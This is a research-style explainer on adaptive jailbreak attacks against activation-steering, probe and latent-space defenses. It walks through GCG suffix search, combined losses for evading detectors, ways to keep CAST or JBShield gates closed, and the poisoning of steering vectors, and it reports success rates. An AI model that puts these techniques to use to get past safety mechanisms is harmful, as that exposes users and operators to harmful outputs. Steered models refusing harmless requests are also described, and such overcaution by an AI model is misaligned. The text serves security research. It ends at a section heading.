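# Adaptive attacks against activation steering and latent-space defenses

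## How steering defenses change a model's internal state

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and describes its changes as local and reversible. Some researchers use steering to shift a model's style or choice of topic, and others use it to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. Related defenses read the activations without changing them, or train the model to produce different ones. Published success rates for these defenses are often high, but it is an open question how effective they remain against an attacker who knows about them.

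### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that appears often in this literature, the list has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a second part, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as reading from a token's running vector and then adding its result back in. This running vector, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation,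 written h, is the value of the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A vector that a defender adds at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer, just as if layer 14 had written it. But an attacker who can only type a prompt still indirectly determines what every layer computes, and therefore the activations to which the defender's vector is added.

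### Jailbreaks and GCG

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak attack as a method that turns a plain harmful prompt into an adversarial one to get a response that serves the original prompt's harmful purpose. An attack therefore fails if the model rambles or translates the request instead of answering it, even though the model has not refused. The paper tests attacks that include role-play, ciphers, translation into languages with little training data, and strings of tokens optimized by automated search.

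The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It appends a suffix to the harmful request and looks for suffix tokens that make a target response likely. The target is only an opening that agrees to the request, on the theory that a model that starts to comply will usually continue. The search minimizes the loss −log p(target | request + suffix). Because tokens are discrete, it can't adjust them gradually, so it uses a gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token at each suffix position would lower the loss. These estimates are rough, so the search runs the model on a sample of the promising substitutions, keeps the best one and repeats the process. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from the open model Vicuna. Computing the gradient requires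 access to the weights, although some suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Anyone who runs the search can also add terms to the loss.

### The refusal direction

What does such a suffix do inside the model? The usual answer goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a chat model on all of them and recorded activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the chat format hands over to the model's reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

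r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Individual prompts differ in topic, length and wording. Averaging removes most of that variation and leaves the systematic difference between the two sets. This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The team then used new prompts to choose r, which had to stop refusals when removed, cause refusals when added, and otherwise change the model little.

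Adding r replaces h with h + r at every token, at the layer r came from. Removing r, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation, deletes the component of h along r. The new activation is h − (r̂·h)r̂, where r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and they applied this at every layer and every token. Across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablation sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions and led to unsafe answers. Addition made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

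Arditi and colleagues presented this as an attack. Anyone with the weights can build the ablation into them permanently, for less than $5 of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model, with little change in scores on most standard tests. Steering defenses use the same finding to push activations toward refusal. They are at some disadvantage, because the team's measurements suggest that adding a vector disturbs a model's ordinary text prediction more than ablation does.

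Arditi and colleagues also took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. At the last token, the model's activations had a large component along the refusal direction when the instructions had no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, that component fell to roughly the level of harmless prompts. The eight attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) that normally contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The paper's evidence for this mechanism comes from one suffix on one small model. The finding is also in some tension with an earlier result, which the paper cites, that suffixes leave a model's representation of *harmfulness* largely intact.

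Later work helps explain that conflict. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews a 2025 paper by Zhao and others (not the AdaSteer group) that extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The same review covers Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions, each of which can mediate refusal.

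The 2024 paper is the historical starting point, but its "single direction" is now better read as an approximation whose usefulness depends on the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) still found one direction in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, whose ablation took the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning partly resists steering unless the model regenerates it with the steering switched on. Most of the defenses that follow come from experiments on chat models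 that don't write out their reasoning first.

### Three forms of steering

Let r be the steering vector and α the dose, the strength with which the defender applies it. Steering defenses then come in three forms:

- fixed addition: h′ = h + αr
- gated addition: h′ = h + g(h)αr, where g(h) is either 0 or 1
- input-scaled addition: h′ = h + α(h)r, where the input's own activations set the dose

Fixed addition is the oldest and least selective method. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show that a small Qwen model with a refusal vector always on refused to name two countries that use the euro. They added a gate that compares the activation h with a second vector and applies the steering only when the similarity crosses a threshold. Input-scaled methods instead vary the steering strength with the input. AdaSteer sets its strengths from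 an input's position along two directions. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) work on models that also take images, and subtract a harmful direction in proportion to how closely the activation already points along it. Both papers call their steering "adaptive" in the sense that its strength varies, which is unrelated to adaptive attacks, the term for attacks designed with knowledge of the defense.

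An example with invented numbers shows how the forms differ. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is its component along the refusal direction, r = (1, 0), and the second measures how harmful the content looks. Later layers produce a refusal whenever the first entry exceeds 1. The dose α is 2, and the gate opens when the second entry exceeds 0.5. For the input-scaled version, α(h) equals the second entry, or zero if that entry is negative. Without a defense, the model answers all three prompts below.

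| Prompt | h | Fixed | Gated | Input-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about baking bread | (−0.5, −1) | (1.5, −1): refuses | (−0.5, −1): answers | (−0.5, −1): answers |
| How to kill a frozen computer process | (0, 0.8) | (2, 0.8): refuses | (2, 0.8): refuses | (0.8, 0.8): answers |
| Jailbroken harmful request | (−0.5, 2) | (1.5, 2): refuses | (1.5, 2): refuses | (1.5, 2): refuses |

All three stop the jailbreak, and they differ in what they cost the honest user. On this table the input-scaled defense looks best.

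If an attacker rewords the request so that the second entry falls to 0.4 while the first stays at −0.5, the gate stays closed and the input-scaled dose shrinks to 0.4, which raises the first entry only to −0.1. The gated and input-scaled models both answer. The model with fixed addition still refuses, because its dose doesn't depend on the prompt and lifts the first entry to 1.5. To get past it, the attacker has to push the first entry down to −1 or below before the vector is added, or find a way to get a harmful answer that doesn't depend on that entry. Gating and input scaling spare the bread question because their doses depend on the prompt, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

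In a real model, a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts would probably have components along both axes of the toy example, and Arditi and colleagues concede that their refusal direction might partly represent "harm" or "danger". Experiments would have to show whether real prompts can move real activations in these ways.

### Probes and training

A probe is a small classifier that reads h without changing it and returns a score, typically by taking the dot product of h with a learned weight vector and adding a constant. An operator can use the score to block a reply or alert a human. A gate is in effect a probe whose output controls a steering vector. Some systems separate detection from steering. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a defense with one component that detects jailbreaks from activations and another that edits activations to counter them.

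Training-based defenses such as circuit breakers change the model's weights so that harmful requests produce different activations. They require no extra step when the model runs.

Defenses that use probes, steering or changes to the weights overlap. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that adds a linear probe's weight vector to activations as a steering vector, and a weight edit can exactly reproduce the ablation of Arditi and colleagues. The attacker's task still differs by type of defense. Against a probe, the attacker has to keep the score low while still getting the answer. Against steering, the attacker needs a prompt whose answer stays harmful after the activations are edited. A retrained model has no separate component to evade, so the attacker has to find inputs that the training did not cover.

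### Attack success rate, judges and benign utility

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack worked. If the attacker gets several tries, a goal normally counts as soon as one try succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate how more tries raise this rate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time scores 1% with one try and about 60% with 90 tries, so a success rate means little without the number of tries.

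A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

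The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks several language-model judges against human labels and finds that their accuracy is close to chance under attack and that some attacks owe much of their apparent success to judge errors. The human annotators saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the finding applies to the hard cases that attacks on defended models tend to produce, not to the many plain refusals.

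A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defense's results also need to include benign utility, meaning how well the defended model still does ordinary work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common measure, the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. In the AdaSteer experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a decoding-time defense called ROSE stopped 79.9% of jailbreaks on average, but its win rate against the undefended model was 2.8%, where 50% would mean no loss.

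A single utility score may not be enough either. In the same experiments, the steering defense InferAligner kept a respectable win rate of 47.2%, but compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 94.4% to 80.5%, a drop that a test of everyday requests would have mostly missed.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma-2 models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as steering strength increased. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. They tested general concepts rather than refusal, so the exact trade-off may differ for a safety vector. Still, a defender who raises the steering strength α to counter a stronger attack should expect more side effects on benign inputs.

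## What makes an attack adaptive, and what the attacker may know

In tests by Zhao and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer stopped an average of 91.9% of jailbreaks, the best result in their comparison. The team used seven existing attack methods, one a well-known role-play prompt and the rest generated with EasyJailbreak, a public toolkit. None of these prompts was designed to exploit the way AdaSteer chooses its steering strength, so the 91.9% measures resistance to static attacks, which are made without regard to the defense. An attacker who studies AdaSteer first might do much better.

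### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

The usual definition of an adaptive attack comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. A threat model states the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the defender changes the defense after a test, the result no longer counts until someone attacks the new version.

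A GCG attack on a steered model is adaptive if the search runs with the steering switched on, so that the defended model scores every candidate suffix. Running GCG against an undefended model and then pasting the resulting suffixes into a steered one is not adaptive, even if the search takes days. Because that search didn't account for the steering, the suffixes may leave the activations where the added vector easily pulls them back toward refusal. If they fail, the experimenter has learned only that these suffixes don't transfer.

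"Adaptive steering" such as AdaSteer's adjusts to each input, but the formula that sets its strength does not change when attackers change tactics. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) uses similar wording for an attack in which the attacker edits the model's activations directly, and this attack broke AdaSteer.

Testing one adaptive attack is rarely enough. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several and scoring the defense on each input against the attack that did best on that input. Suppose one attack works on the first four of ten harmful goals and another works on the next four. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both reaches 80%.

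### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Defenses need adaptive evaluation because robustness is a claim about every possible attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call it a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. The failure of existing attacks is weak evidence for that, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses. They also see no justification for testing against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware that any defense exists.

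Research on language models largely neglected this advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that most defenses are tested against either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic search with a small computing budget. They attacked 12 published defenses, tailoring each attack to the defense's design. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file for a model to read while it works for someone else.

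All of the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how the defended system responds, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to propose new text. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient-based attacks use GCG to choose tokens.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and the training process updates its weights according to their scores.
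- In search, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, much as an evolutionary algorithm mutates its survivors.
- Human red-teamers do it by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the 12 defenses had originally reported success rates near zero. The automated attacks did far better:

| Type of defense | Defense | Adaptive attack success |
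|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% (static attacks: as low as 1%) |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (static attacks: 2%) |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
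| | MELON | 95% |

These figures show that a near-zero result against static attacks predicts little about how a defense will perform against adaptive ones. They can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks differ and the team chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defense.

None of the 12 defenses used steering. The most similar was Circuit Breakers, a training-based defense that also targets activations. A reinforcement-learning attacker beat it on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, by changing only the text of the prompt. That attacker had received the method section of the Circuit Breakers paper, and its score drew on the target model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat user doesn't see. So text alone can defeat a defense that works on internal representations, but whether it can defeat one that adds a vector at run time would need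 separate testing. The paper also provides little evidence about gradient attacks on steering. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models and used them against only one defense, RPO.

The failure of an automated adaptive attack is only limited evidence that a defense is safe. On a selected subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.

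### The attacker's two goals

An attacker on a defended model wants a particular behavior, such as a harmful answer, and also needs the defense not to stop it. A search can pursue both by minimizing a combined loss:

L(x) = L_behavior(x) + λ·L_defense(x)

Here x is the prompt. The first term falls as the behavior the attacker wants becomes more likely, the second falls as the defense becomes less likely to intervene, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

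Data Sentinel shows why the second term matters. This defense instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the input is flagged because the text has presumably hijacked the detector. An attacker who optimizes only for hijacking the target model will usually hijack the detector too, so the attack will be flagged. Nasr and colleagues therefore scored each attempt both on how likely the target model was to produce the attacker's text and on how likely the detector was to repeat its key. The successful prompts redefined the task in a way that didn't stop the detector from repeating its key.

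Optimizing only for evasion can also fail, because a prompt that evades detection may not get a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar tested suffixes against JBShield, an activation-based detector. Suffixes that only suppressed refusal succeeded 6.1% of the time. Those that only lowered one of the detector's two scores succeeded 0% or 50% of the time, depending on the score, and a combined objective reached up to 53.4%. The 50% result shows that optimizing for one goal sometimes achieves most of the other, but an attacker has to run the experiment to find out.

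The second term depends on the kind of steering. Always-on steering involves no decision that an attacker could influence, so the attacker can drop L_defense and compute L_behavior with the vector switched on. Against a gated defense, the attacker can either keep the gate closed or let it open and look for a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite the steering.

Both terms only approximate the attacker's goal, and a search will exploit any difference between them and that goal. In the tests on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker could choose the phrase it had to make the model say. It learned to repeat a string many times in the prompt, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned high scores but revealed almost nothing about the defense. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

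### A ladder of access

How well an attacker can pursue these goals depends on what they know and what they can touch. For steering defenses, it helps to separate six levels:

| Access | What it allows | A realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and keeping the ones that work | A customer of a chat service who doesn't know that the operator steers the model |
| The method | Aiming at a known component, such as a gate | A customer who has read the paper that the operator's defense follows |
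| A rebuilt copy | Running a gradient search on a private replica, then sending the result to the real system | The operator serves an open-weight model and fitted the vector with a public recipe |
| The exact vector, dose and threshold | Running the gradient search on the defense as deployed | The operator uses a published vector with its recommended settings, or an employee leaks them |
| Input embeddings | Optimizing continuous vectors that match no real token | A service that accepts embeddings in place of text |
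| Hidden activations | Canceling or overriding the steering inside the model | A service that lets customers steer the model themselves |

At the first four levels the attacker gains knowledge but still has to express the attack as text, while the last two add control. Some published tests cover several of these levels. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), for example, tests a steering defense against prompt injection with queries, with a rebuilt copy and with the exact vector.

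The infrastructure needed for the cases near the top of the table exists. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) cites three examples: ready-made vectors for popular open models on the sharing site Hugging Face; llama.cpp, a program for running models locally that applies a downloaded vector through a single option; and a paid service from Goodfire that lets customers steer hosted models. Models that accept images offer a milder form of embedding access. Their software converts pixels into continuous vectors, so a user who uploads an image has finer control over the model's input than someone who types.

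Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has every kind of access in the table, but they don't need to attack a steering vector because they can delete the line of code that adds it. Attacks on embeddings and activations are therefore mostly useful as worst-case tests. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack that exceeds a defense's stated threat model can be valuable research but doesn't break the defense. If a defense is meant only to withstand typed prompts, a successful embedding attack shows that a weakness exists somewhere in the continuous space, but not whether real tokens can reach it.

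An attacker who can only type prompts can sometimes obtain part of the power of one who edits activations, though how much depends on the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) modifies GCG to look for a suffix that reproduces the activations a steering vector would have caused. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the suffix matched the vector's effect almost perfectly. The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal. Those suffixes did well when judged by whether the reply avoided stock refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded under HarmBench's stricter classifier.

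An attacker's computing power is separate from their access. The original GCG attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token suffix. An attack with a much smaller budget may fail because it stopped early. Nasr and colleagues assume a well-funded attacker and argue that a defense gives no real security if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in 24 hours.

All these attackers leave the defender's vector unchanged, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues study an attacker who tampers with it before anyone uses it. They changed 4–6% of the tokens in the example texts used to build a harmless-looking vector, such as one for Spanish replies, which made the vector suppress refusal too. Ordinary harmful requests then succeeded 20–55% of the time. Removing the refusal component from the poisoned vector undid about 82% of the damage. Better prompts or gates wouldn't address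 this attack, because the problem is whether the defender can trust the vector's supplier.

### Can a defender count on secrecy?

A defender might accept that an attacker with the exact vector would win, but still feel safe because real attackers don't have it. This assumes that attackers don't know the method, can't run the model, can't rebuild the vector, can't extract it through queries, and can't succeed without it.

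The first premise is the weakest. Since the 1880s, cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle and assumed that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and reject the idea that a defender can keep the algorithm hidden, even from attackers who only send queries. Steering defenses have particularly little to hide, because the published ones mostly consist of a direction, a few layers, a steering strength and sometimes a gate. An attacker who suspects steering could guess the general design and try the main variants.

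An attacker can usually run a model only if its operator has released the weights. A steering vector has meaning only in the activation space of the model it came from, so an attacker without the weights can't compute it directly. This protects closed models as long as their weights stay secret, but the protection is incomplete because adversarial suffixes found on open models sometimes work on closed ones. Most of this research uses open-weight models, which an attacker can run.

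Rebuilding the vector looks easy for an attacker who has the weights. The recipes take averages, so two people following the same one should get similar results. They also need little data. Zhao and colleagues fitted AdaSteer's directions for Llama 3.1 with 15 harmful prompts that the model had answered, plus equal numbers of refused and benign ones, all from public datasets. When Russinovich rebuilt the CounterSteer vector as an attacker would, its cosine similarity to the deployed vector was 0.974–0.977, where 1 means the same direction. But this attacker had the original fitting samples and only had to regenerate the labels. A defender who fits a vector on private data may do somewhat better. How much better is unclear, since a vector that depended heavily on the private sample would also be a poor estimate of anything general about the model.

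Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key in an otherwise public system, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it. A steering vector has trouble meeting the first condition. If refusal depends on a particular direction in the model, refitting the vector yields nearly the same one, so the defender can't replace the leaked secret with a new one.

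The second condition is harder to judge. Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a classifier's output. An attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Subtraction won't recover a steering vector, because it is added in the middle of the network and many nonlinear layers follow it. Still, an attacker with a copy of the open model could compare its unsteered replies with the service's replies and look for the vector that best explains the difference. A gate's threshold seems more exposed, because an attacker could send increasingly suspicious prompts and note where the replies change.

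A defender could instead draw the dose at random for each request. Kerckhoffs' principle permits fresh randomness as long as the attacker may know its distribution. But the useful range is narrow, because low doses let jailbreaks through and high doses harm ordinary answers. An attacker could therefore optimize a prompt against the top of the range and expect it to work at many lower doses.

Experiments on MELON contradict the last premise, that an attack without the secret will fail. This defense runs the model twice on the same material, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, the planted text must have caused it, and MELON flags the text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this mechanism, because some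 injections happened to trigger the action only in the normal run. With full knowledge of the paper and its implementation, the attacker soon found injections designed to behave differently when the task was to summarize, and success rose to 95%.

MELON isn't a steering defense, so the figures could differ for a steering vector. But the result suggests that keeping a defense secret makes attacks harder, which can be worthwhile for an operator mainly worried about casual misuse. Researchers still have no reason to leave informed attackers out of their tests. When a study reports a low success rate for an attacker who didn't know the defense, the rate for an informed attacker could be much higher.

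### Four places where steering can fail

An informed attacker would aim at a steering defense's gate, push, direction or coverage, since it can fail in any of these. The earlier toy example with a two-entry activation included the first three.

The gate fails when a harmful prompt scores below the threshold, so the steering never switches on. This may have happened in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where the gated steering of Lee and colleagues stopped every role-play jailbreak on Llama 3.1 but no cipher jailbreaks on any of three models. A gate fitted to plainly worded requests may not recognize an encoded one. But the published numbers are also consistent with the gate opening and the steering being too weak.

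The push fails when the steering switches on but doesn't move the activations far enough. Zhao and colleagues found that the steering strength needed to produce a refusal rises almost linearly with how far a prompt's activations lie on the compliant side. AdaSteer raises its strength accordingly, but only up to a cap, because very strong steering can garble the model's output. In principle, a prompt far enough on the compliant side would need more strength than the cap allows. Scaling the steering to the input makes the gate and the push harder to tell apart, as the shrinking dose in the toy example showed.

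A direction can fail even at full strength if the harmful behavior doesn't depend on it. A vector fitted on one style of attack may miss another. Russinovich found, for example, that blandly worded injections got past a vector fitted on injections that claimed authority. A probe's weight vector may also not work for steering, even if the probe detects attacks accurately. Two directions in the same study cleanly separated successful injections from failed ones, but adding or subtracting them didn't change the model's behavior in the expected way.

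Coverage fails when the decision to comply forms at tokens or layers that the defense doesn't edit. AdaSteer steers every token at every layer, while CounterSteer edits only the tokens of retrieved documents, at three layers. Narrow coverage avoids side effects on ordinary text, but an attacker could try to get the model to paraphrase the malicious instruction in its output, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. If a defense reads or edits a single layer, the attacker can look for a prompt that appears harmless at that layer but regains its effect in later layers.

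## Keeping a harmfulness gate from firing

The defense applies its steering vector only when the gate fires, so an attacker who can keep the gate from firing does not have to overcome the steering. Whether this is practical depends on what the gate measures, and on whether a prompt can keep that measurement in the range the gate treats as harmless and still get a harmful answer.

### How a condition vector works

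Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the gated method of Lee and colleagues, uses two vectors. A behavior vector v pushes the model toward refusal. A condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful one, and determines whether the push happens at all. The rule is

h′ = h + f(s)·α·v

where s is a score computed from the activation, and f(s) is 1 if s crosses a threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't.

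The vector c is based on what users ask, and v on how models reply. For c, the team had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and matched each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction that best separated the two sets. For v, they used ordinary instructions followed by typical openings of a refusal or an agreement.

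The score s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. Since the projection lies along c, s equals |cos(h, c)|, which is 0 when h is perpendicular to c and 1 when they are parallel. In practice, CAST also applies a tanh function to the projection. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. On Hermes 2 Pro, the gate used layer 7 and opened when s fell below 0.048. Once the gate opens, CAST adds v at every later step of the reply.

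The gate was quite selective on requests not designed to evade it. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones.

### What a closed gate lets through

When f(s) is 0, the rule reduces to h′ = h, and the model computes exactly as it would without the defense. Two prompts with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of θ, so that one is steered at full strength and the other is not steered at all. Increasing α has no effect on the unsteered prompt.

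The gate therefore limits how much the push can achieve. Let m be the share of attack prompts that the gate misses, u the success rate of those prompts on the undefended model, and d the success rate of the prompts that do get steered. Then

success rate = m·u + (1 − m)·d ≥ m·u

Suppose the gate misses 10% of attack prompts, and 80% of those would work on the undefended model. The attack then succeeds at least 8% of the time, even if steering stops every attack the gate catches. A stronger steering vector can't lower that 8%, because steering is only applied when the gate fires.

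A defender can measure m, the share of attack prompts that keep the gate closed, on a fixed set of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker picks prompts that raise m, and as m approaches 1, the overall success rate approaches u, the success rate among prompts that keep the gate closed. Because u could be low, raising m may not be enough to get harmful answers often. If the model's internal harm signal and its tendency to refuse always rose and fell together, a prompt that suppressed refusal would usually keep the gate closed too, but if they can vary separately, a prompt may do one without the other.

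### Harmfulness and refusal can come apart

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Much as Arditi and colleagues had done, they took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, using 300 of each, but they did so at two token positions. The last token of the user's instruction gave the harmfulness direction, and a chat-format token just after it gave the refusal direction. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. When two directions are nearly perpendicular, an activation can have a large component along one and almost none along the other.

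The team then took successful jailbreaks of three types and measured both components at layer 27:

| Prompt | How it works | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | No disguise | active | active |
| DAN | Gives the model a persona without rules | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewording the request | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a coding task | suppressed | suppressed |

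Gated steering is best suited to DAN prompts. Their harmfulness reading is high enough to open the gate, and the steering vector can then supply the missing refusal. PAIR and CodeAttack prompts could leave a harmfulness gate closed, so the vector would not be applied.

The PAIR result is odd because the model answered those prompts even though they activated the refusal direction. The plots show where successful jailbreaks end up, but don't by themselves show why they succeeded. The pattern was less clear on Qwen 2.5 7B. At the plotted layer, DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high components along both directions, yet in their layer-by-layer description, Chua and colleagues report that PAIR suppresses harmfulness on Qwen too. CodeAttack prompts overlapped with benign ones on both models. Chua and colleagues left GCG out of the comparison because they relied on the earlier analysis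 by Arditi and colleagues.

They also tested CAST against four ordinary jailbreak methods. It had a small effect on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the average success rate from 43.0% to 35.5%. Persuasion attacks fell from 65.5% to 48.8%, PAIR from 47.0% to 37.3%, and CodeAttack only from 35.0% to 34.3%. As with the cipher jailbreaks, the CodeAttack result could mean either that the gate didn't fire or that the steering was too weak. PAIR's success rate fell by more than its suppressed harmfulness reading would suggest, perhaps because CAST's condition vector averages over all the tokens of a prompt, so it differs from the direction in the table.

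The gate was also less selective than in the original tests. Refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 10.9% to 28.3%.

### JBShield's two scores

The most detailed attack on a gate so far targets *JBShield*, a defense that checks for two signals. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that a model usually still recognizes the harmful content in a jailbreak (the toxic concept), but that something else in the prompt (the jailbreak concept) overrides this recognition.

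To calibrate the defense, they collect 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks of one type. The main direction of the differences between harmful and harmless activations gives a toxic vector v_t. The main direction of the differences between jailbreak and harmful activations gives a jailbreak vector v_j. Each vector has its own layer, which is the one where the two sets of prompts differ most. For a new prompt, JBShield takes the activation h of the last token at the relevant layer and computes two scores:

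- toxic score: s_t = cos(h − average harmless activation, v_t)
- jailbreak score: s_j = cos(h − average harmful activation, v_j)

The detector flags a prompt only if the toxic score s_t and the jailbreak score s_j both reach their thresholds. This rule is sensibly intended to avoid unnecessary intervention. A plain harmful request should raise only s_t, and the model will normally refuse it without help. Harmless role-play might raise only s_j, and the user should get an answer.

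JBShield also has a mitigation stage, which steers activations by adding a multiple of v_t at the toxic layer and subtracting a multiple of v_j at the jailbreak layer. The calibration prompts determine the size of each change. The addition, for example, is as large as the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along v_t. The published descriptions disagree about when this happens. Zhang and colleagues describe it as running after the detector has flagged a prompt. Derya and Sunar, who attacked the system, describe two independent triggers, with a high toxic score causing the addition and a high jailbreak score causing the subtraction.

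Mitigation cut the average success rate of nine existing jailbreak methods on five models from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues also built adaptive attacks from three search methods by adding terms that weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. The GCG version had no success in 50 attempts on Llama 3 8B and reached a 14% success rate on Mistral 7B. The AutoDAN version reached 18% on Vicuna 7B.

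Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The bigger uncertainty is how good the search was. Derya and Sunar could find neither the exact loss nor a public implementation of it, and their own attack ended up with the same goal of a low toxic score and a high jailbreak score.

### Breaking the AND rule

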